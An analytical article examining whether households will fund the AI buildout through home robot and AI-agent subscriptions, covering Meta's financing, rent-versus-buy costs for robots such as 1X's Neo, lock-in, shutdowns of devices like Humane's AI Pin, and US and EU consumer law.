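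Meta could cover a gap of that size from its savings for years. It had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, slightly more than its long-term debt of $80.92 billion. But it had also committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mainly on data centres, other AI infrastructure and cloud computing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026). According to a company filing, management presented three scenarios to the board in May, and in all of them Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

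Five days after publishing its results, Meta sold $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones, according to *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) reports that Meta will receive the proceeds from the ordinary shares only when its agreements with the banks settle, which must happen by 19 November 2027.

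Meta plans to sell up to $60 billion more in a new class of nonvoting shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) lists raising capital as one purpose of these shares, which the company could sell without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Almazora notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sold $84.75 billion of shares in June.

Gerut reports that Meta also told investors it would move some investment from Reality Labs, its devices division, to AI. For now, this shift takes money from devices, which in Ulanoff's account are supposed to bring money in. Meta has not disclosed whether the division's robotics group will lose any funding.

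### What it would mean to "fund" the buildout

TechRadar's headline claim that readers would "end up paying for" the AI revolution could mean that household fees would cover the whole cost, add to Meta's other income, or help persuade investors to put up the money.

Robot subscriptions cannot cover the whole cost of Meta's AI buildout in any period for which the company has published plans. Covering the whole industry's spending would take even more robots. Gerut cites an estimate that technology companies will spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Covering the 2026 spending would take 132 million robots at $499 a month for a year, or about one for every household in the United States.

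Muse could come closer if it eventually earns more per user than Meta's apps do, as Zuckerberg expects, according to Bell (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Zuckerberg put the apps' figure at a few hundred dollars a year, Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Meta's worldwide average is closer to $70, so he was probably describing the United States and Canada, where Muse is available. At $300 a year each, about 480 million users would bring in $145 billion. Meta says it is building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

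However, most of that income would not come from subscriptions. Meta now plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Shopping is already the agent's most common use, and Zuckerberg told investors that the average purchase was more than $200. At a hypothetical 5% fee, two $200 purchases a month by someone who doesn't subscribe would earn Meta $20, the same as the cheaper subscription.

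Household fees can add to Meta's other income. Muse subscriptions already do so on a small scale, and a million robots rented at $499 a month would be a respectable business, bringing in about $6 billion a year. But Meta's advertising revenue is growing by much more than robot rentals could plausibly add. It was 26% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). That increase, about $13 billion in a single quarter, is more than two million rented robots would bring in over a year.

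Meta credits AI with some of that growth, because better recommendations keep people on its apps for longer and better targeting makes adverts more valuable. If so, AI is already helping to pay for itself without subscriptions. But in July, Deutsche Bank analysts saw little clear evidence that generative AI was earning Meta extra money on Facebook and Instagram.

Consumer AI currently matters most for persuading investors. Zuckerberg gave them the figures for Muse on 21 October, and Meta launched its share sale on the 26th. Almazora writes that the company's case for its spending rests largely on the agent, although its chief financial officer, Susan Li, does not expect the AI businesses to start adding revenue until 2027. This supports Ulanoff's weaker claim, about justifying the spending. But Meta made its case with an app that is mostly free. A robot would give Meta something else to show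 investors if it proved popular, but would probably do harm if it didn't.

Advertisers and, increasingly, shareholders and lenders currently provide most of the money for Meta's buildout. If the revenue never arrives, the investors who funded it will bear much of the loss.

### Whether AI needs a robot to win people over

Ulanoff argues that companies need robots because AI is increasingly unpopular. He is right that many people dislike it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. An NBC News poll in March 2026 found that 46% of registered voters had negative feelings about AI and 26% had positive ones.

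The claim that opinion is "increasingly" negative is harder to confirm. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then hardly moved over the next two years. Opinion may well have worsened since, but NBC's result can't show whether it has because NBC asked a different question.

Dislike of AI has not stopped people from using it. In the same Pew survey, 62% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a week, and 73% were willing to let it help at least a little with everyday tasks. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users worldwide in February 2026. These figures are evidence against the idea that companies have to hide AI in a robot to get it into people's homes.

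Many people can use AI and still dislike it. Someone might ask a chatbot to rewrite an awkward email while worrying that the same technology will take their job or do their children's homework. Polls about AI in general mostly measure those worries, while app downloads reflect whether people find the chatbot useful.

Few of these people pay, and the simplest explanation is that the free versions are good enough. Based on OpenAI's figures, about 94% of ChatGPT's weekly users have no consumer subscription. Some have access through an employer, but most use the free version.

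Ulanoff's argument is stronger if the robot is meant to get people to pay for AI rather than to start using it, since they already use it. One household paying $499 a month brings in about as much revenue as 25 paying $20. The advantage is smaller after Meta pays for the machine. In the invented example, Meta would keep $1,488 a year from each robot, compared with $120 from a Muse subscriber if it kept half the fee. A company with many free users and few paying ones could reasonably find that attractive if it could afford to build the robots first.

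## Whether robot buyers would be tied to a monthly fee

Ulanoff's argument ends with the claim that a home robot will need its maker's AI service, so its owner will have to keep paying. Whether that follows depends a lot on whether the household rented or bought the robot. A family can return a disappointing rental, but one that bought its robot for $20,000 may face lock-in, meaning that leaving would cost so much that staying is the only sensible choice. It may keep paying for a service it dislikes because the robot is useless without it.

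### How an owner gets stuck

The cost of replacing the robot would tie a family to its maker's monthly fee. The $20,000 already spent isn't in itself a reason to stay, because it is gone whether or not the family keeps paying. Suppose (with invented figures) that the family could sell its robot for $5,000, and that a rival's robot costs $20,000 and would last five years. Switching would cost $15,000, or $250 a month over those five years. The maker of the old robot could charge up to $250 a month more than the rival for its service before the family saved anything by leaving. If nobody would buy the old robot, that limit would rise to $333.

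The maker also needs a way to stop the robot from working when its owner doesn't pay the fee. If the software that plans the robot's chores runs on the maker's servers, the maker can refuse requests from lapsed accounts.

Over the months the robot also maps the rooms, learns which cupboard the mugs go in and perhaps picks up how the family likes its towels folded. Another company's robot might be able to use the map, if the original maker let the owner export it. The towel-folding would be much harder to transfer, because the robot stores a skill like that as numbers in a neural network trained for its own cameras, joints and fingers. A robot with different hands would get little use from those numbers, so the family would have to teach it again.

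Finally, the owner has no other software to install. A Windows user can put Linux on the same laptop only because developers have spent decades making it work on such machines. Developers are unlikely to do that for a robot that a few thousand people own, especially if the maker locks it. If Bosworth's licensing plan put Meta's software on many robots, a family might replace the robot's body and keep its skills, which would make the family less dependent on the manufacturer but more dependent on Meta.

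A maker still can't charge whatever it likes, because an owner can always stop using the robot and do the chores some other way. A home robot's toughest competitor at the moment is probably a cleaner. InsideEVs' *Man Preorders Tesla Optimus Competitor’s Humanoid Robot For A $500/Month Subscription* relayed one commenter's suggestion that $500 a month would be better spent on a cleaning service.

### What could run without a service

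1X's Neo uses the same Jetson Thor computer that Max reportedly carries. That computer could handle balance, walking, avoiding furniture, recharging and any chore the robot had already learned. It could also run a modest language model that understands simple requests, such as one for the blue cup. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes Neo's language model as built in, so the model might work without an internet connection, but the description doesn't prove it.

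Some functions need an internet connection. The largest AI models are too big to run on a robot's battery-powered computer. Developers train new skills on racks of processors, using recordings from many robots. An owner checking on the robot from work has to reach it over the internet, as does a human operator who takes control of it.

After its subscription ended, a home robot could therefore, in principle, keep doing every chore it had already learned but learn no new ones. The maker could still require a paid account for the robot to keep doing those chores.

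### Neo's terms

1X opened orders for Neo in October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered it for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with delivery at an unspecified later date. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) reports that renters must commit to six months. By November 2026, Neo was still a new product at best. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that production was under way in Hayward, California, and that 1X planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year.

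| | Buying Neo | Renting Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20,000 | $499 a month |
| Least a customer can spend | $20,000 | $2,994, for six months |
| Delivery | First | Later |
| What the price covers | The robot, a three-year warranty and "premium support" | The robot and its use |
| Leaving | The owner keeps the robot | The customer returns it |
| What works without a plan | Unclear | Nothing, because the robot goes back |

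SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes what buyers get, and Jungco's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Promises Help With Household Chores* (2025) describes the rental.

Forty months of rent on Neo come to $19,960, roughly the purchase price, and a buyer's warranty would have run out shortly before then. Over five years, renting would cost $29,940, which is $9,940 more than buying. But if a buyer also had to pay more than about $166 a month for a service from the start, owning Neo for five years would cost more than renting it, even before any repairs.

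It is not clear whether owners will have to pay a monthly fee. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) leave pricing and subscription details to the point of purchase and allow 1X to change prices until it accepts the order. According to one unconfirmed account from November 2025, buyers would get three years of remote help and then pay about $500 a month for it. Over five years, an owner on those terms would pay roughly $2,000 more than someone who rented throughout, which makes the account a little hard to believe.

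The same terms restrict Neo to personal, domestic use and forbid customers to resell it. If the final terms of sale keep that ban and 1X can enforce it, a dissatisfied owner couldn't recover any of the $20,000 by selling the robot. That would increase lock-in, though the ban may have an innocent purpose, such as stopping people from buying early robots to sell at a profit.

Buyers also depend on 1X because much of what they are paying for has yet to arrive. Jang and colleagues say Neo can do tasks such as opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights from the first day, and they promise new abilities with every software update. An owner who lost access to updates would be left with a $20,000 robot that gained no new abilities.

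### Paying for people

Remote operators complicate the idea that Neo's fee pays for AI. When Neo meets a chore it doesn't know, its owner can book a remote operator, whom the company calls a 1X Expert, to guide the robot while it learns. Neo relied heavily on this help in late 2025. Ulanoff wrote in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) that human operators were behind most of Neo's abilities. InsideEVs described a customer who ordered Neo on the $499 plan and regretted it after reading that a person had controlled every move in a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal.

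The cost of an operator rises with every hour of use. If operators cost $20 an hour (another invented figure) and a household used one for half an hour a day, 1X would spend $300 a month on them, or 60% of the rent. A company could hardly provide that indefinitely to someone who had paid once, so it would have a good reason to charge owners for remote help. That money would go on wages, which fits badly with the claim that households will be paying for data centres.

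The need for operators should fall as Neo improves. In January 2026 1X announced an AI model that it said allowed Neo to act in a far wider range of situations. But early owners may not be able to avoid operators altogether. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, anyone who buys Neo in the first rollout must agree to let employees look through its cameras and control it. Owners have a say in when an operator connects and what the operator may do. Jungco quotes Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, as calling this arrangement a "social contract" and saying that the company can't improve the product without its customers' data.

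### What other makers have announced

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in May 2026 that a household could lease the Figure 03 humanoid for about $600 a month and compared this to leasing a car, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure CEO* (2026). Weave Robotics offers both options for Isaac 1, its wheeled laundry robot, as PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* reports. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking refundable $200 deposits for its two-legged robot, Voxel, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign, and the company doesn't expect to deliver it before 2028.

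| Robot | Purchase price | Monthly rent | Months until rent equals price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo | $20,000 | $499 | 40 |
| Isaac 1 | $7,999 | $449 | 18 |
| Figure 03 | Not known | About $600 | Not known |
| Voxel | $20,000 (projected) | Not known | Not known |
| Optimus | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Isaac 1 costs much less than Neo to buy but almost as much to rent. Renting it for more than a year and a half would be expensive, unless Weave's fee covers repairs and support that an owner would have to pay for.

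*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk told investors Tesla could be ready to ship Optimus to customers in 2027. Tesla does not appear to have published household terms, but the way it sells software for its cars may indicate what they would be. Until February 2026, American drivers could buy Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, for a single payment of $8,000. Tesla then made it available only by subscription, at $99 a month. A Tesla car still works without Full Self-Driving, but if Tesla sold the software that runs Optimus only by subscription, the robot would be of very little use without one.

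None of these companies is known to have told buyers that they must pay a monthly fee on top of the purchase price. Sony's Aibo, which requires a cloud plan, is still the clearest example of a home robot sold that way. Makers of home humanoids have so far openly advertised rental, the arrangement with the weakest lock-in.

### The case for paying monthly

Renting has advantages for the customer. Few households have $20,000 to spend on a machine that may not work well. A five-year loan for that amount at 10% interest would cost about $425 a month. Neo's rent is only about $74 more, and a renter can cancel after six months, while a borrower would have to keep paying even if the robot turned out to be useless.

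Robots also wear out. 1X rates Neo's drives for two million cycles at normal load, and for 100,000 at three times that load. A joint that moved 2,000 times a day would reach two million cycles in less than three years. Jungco reports that 1X recommends routine maintenance and will send people to service Neo at home. If 1X owns the robot, it has a strong reason to build one that lasts, because it will probably have to repair or replace a broken one to keep collecting rent.

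Monthly payments also give the maker a reason to keep improving the software, because it loses income whenever a disappointed family returns a rented robot. If the maker has already sold the robot for $20,000, teaching it to load a dishwasher brings in no more money from that owner, though it may attract new customers.

This defence is convincing for renters, who pay only for as long as they choose to keep the robot, although Ulanoff's TechRadar piece about Neo called the rental "$499-a-month-for-ever". The defence is weaker for owners who need a paid service, because they have bought the machine and can't return it. It still justifies charging them something for updates and computing, but not switching off chores that the robot could do with its own computer.

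### When the service ended

Owners risk a fee increase. The maker may also end the service entirely, which has happened to buyers of several AI devices.

Moxie was a small $799 robot that talked with children to help them practise social skills. It relied on language models in the cloud. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that a funding round had collapsed and that it was closing. It warned that it couldn't refund most owners and that Moxie would stop working, so parents had to explain to their children why the robot was going away. Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run a replacement server at home, but this mostly helped families in which somebody was comfortable setting up a server.

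The owners of Humane's AI Pin fared worse. The Pin, a wearable assistant released in 2024, cost $699 plus $24 a month. In February 2025 Humane agreed to sell most of its assets to HP for $116 million. It gave customers ten days' notice that the Pin would no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions, though it could still report its battery level. Humane offered refunds only to customers still within the 90-day return period.

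Most Roomba owners noticed far less when iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The company's main manufacturer, Picea, arranged to take it over, and iRobot said its app and customer support would carry on. Even if the app had shut down, most Roombas would still have cleaned when somebody pressed the button on top. Their owners would have lost schedules, room maps and voice commands, which are useful but not the reason people buy a vacuum cleaner.

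Roomba owners were better protected because the cleaning software runs on the robot and because somebody wanted to keep the business going. A humanoid that stored its chores on board would be more like a Roomba, while one that needed the Muse agent to decide what to do next would be more like an AI Pin, at about 30 times the price.

A robot maker's records of a buyer's home could also pass to another company. 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to sell or transfer customers' information in a merger or bankruptcy, as far as the law and its contracts permit.

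These cases are good evidence that buyers can come to depend on a service, but not that makers exploit that dependence by raising fees, since Embodied and Humane failed because they couldn't make enough money. Meta is in no danger of running out of money, so the more relevant risk for its customers is that it would lose interest, as Amazon did with Astro for Business, a wheeled security robot that cost about $2,350. In July 2024, less than a year after launching it, Amazon told customers that the robot would stop working that September. Amazon gave them a full refund and a $300 credit, which a company about to close could not have done.

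### Alexa and the limits of cheap hardware

Amazon has also tried selling devices cheaply and making its money later. It launched the Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, in 2014, and often sold the smaller versions at or below cost. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, had said in 2012 that Amazon wanted to make money when people used its devices, not when they bought them.

Amazon got hundreds of millions of devices into homes, but that did not give it a way to charge for them. People used Alexa a great deal, mostly to play music, set timers and ask about the weather. Few used it to shop, which was how Amazon had hoped to make money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindle readers and Fire TV, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

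In 2025 Amazon introduced Alexa+, a more capable version of Alexa built on newer AI models, for $19.99 a month. It was free for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video subscription, which cost $14.99 a month. Almost nobody had a reason to pay for Alexa+ alone, so its price mainly served to promote Prime. People who didn't want either subscription could keep using the original Alexa.

This is encouraging for consumers, but it may not apply to robots. An Echo Dot costs about $50, so a customer who dislikes a new fee can easily replace it with a Google speaker. The owner of a $20,000 humanoid can't replace it as easily. Amazon's experience is more useful as a warning to Meta, whose customers might also use a cheap robot only for things that earn the company nothing.

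### What buyers are told, and what the law requires

The companies disclosed most of the fees in these cases, including Neo's rent and Humane's $24 charge, but buyers couldn't find out how long the service would last or what would still work afterwards. In 2024, US Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages for 184 connected products and found that almost 89% did not disclose how long the maker would provide software updates. This gives some support to the idea of a hidden cost, though the hidden problem is more often an early end to the product than a secret monthly charge.

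The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, a US federal law, requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had broken this law by enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. A stricter federal rule, known as "click to cancel", would have required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025. California has a similar requirement and also makes companies give notice before they raise a subscription price.

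These laws do not forbid a minimum term like Neo's six months if the seller discloses it, and they do not cap the fee. They protect renters well, because a renter who cancels loses nothing else. An owner can cancel just as easily, but these laws do not oblige the maker to keep the robot working.

No general U.S. federal law requires a company to keep its servers running for people who bought its devices. Owners may have a claim if the company broke a warranty or misled them about how long the product would work. The closest precedent is the Revolv, a $300 hub for controlling lights and locks, which Google's Nest division switched off in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission investigated whether disabling it was unfair to customers but took no action, partly because Nest had sold few of the hubs and was offering refunds.

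Buyers in the European Union have stronger rights. Sellers must supply the updates a connected product needs to work as agreed, for as long as a consumer can reasonably expect them, and a court would surely expect more than a year or two of updates for a $20,000 robot. If the sale includes a continuing digital service, the seller is responsible for it for at least two years. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also let owners obtain the data their connected products generate and pass it to another company. That might cover a robot's sensor readings, but probably not the skills the maker had developed from them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time.

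Even these rights are useful only if there is a company to enforce them against. A European law on updates would have done little for Moxie's owners once Embodied had run out of money. Meta's customers would be much better placed, because Meta could afford refunds and regulators could pursue it.
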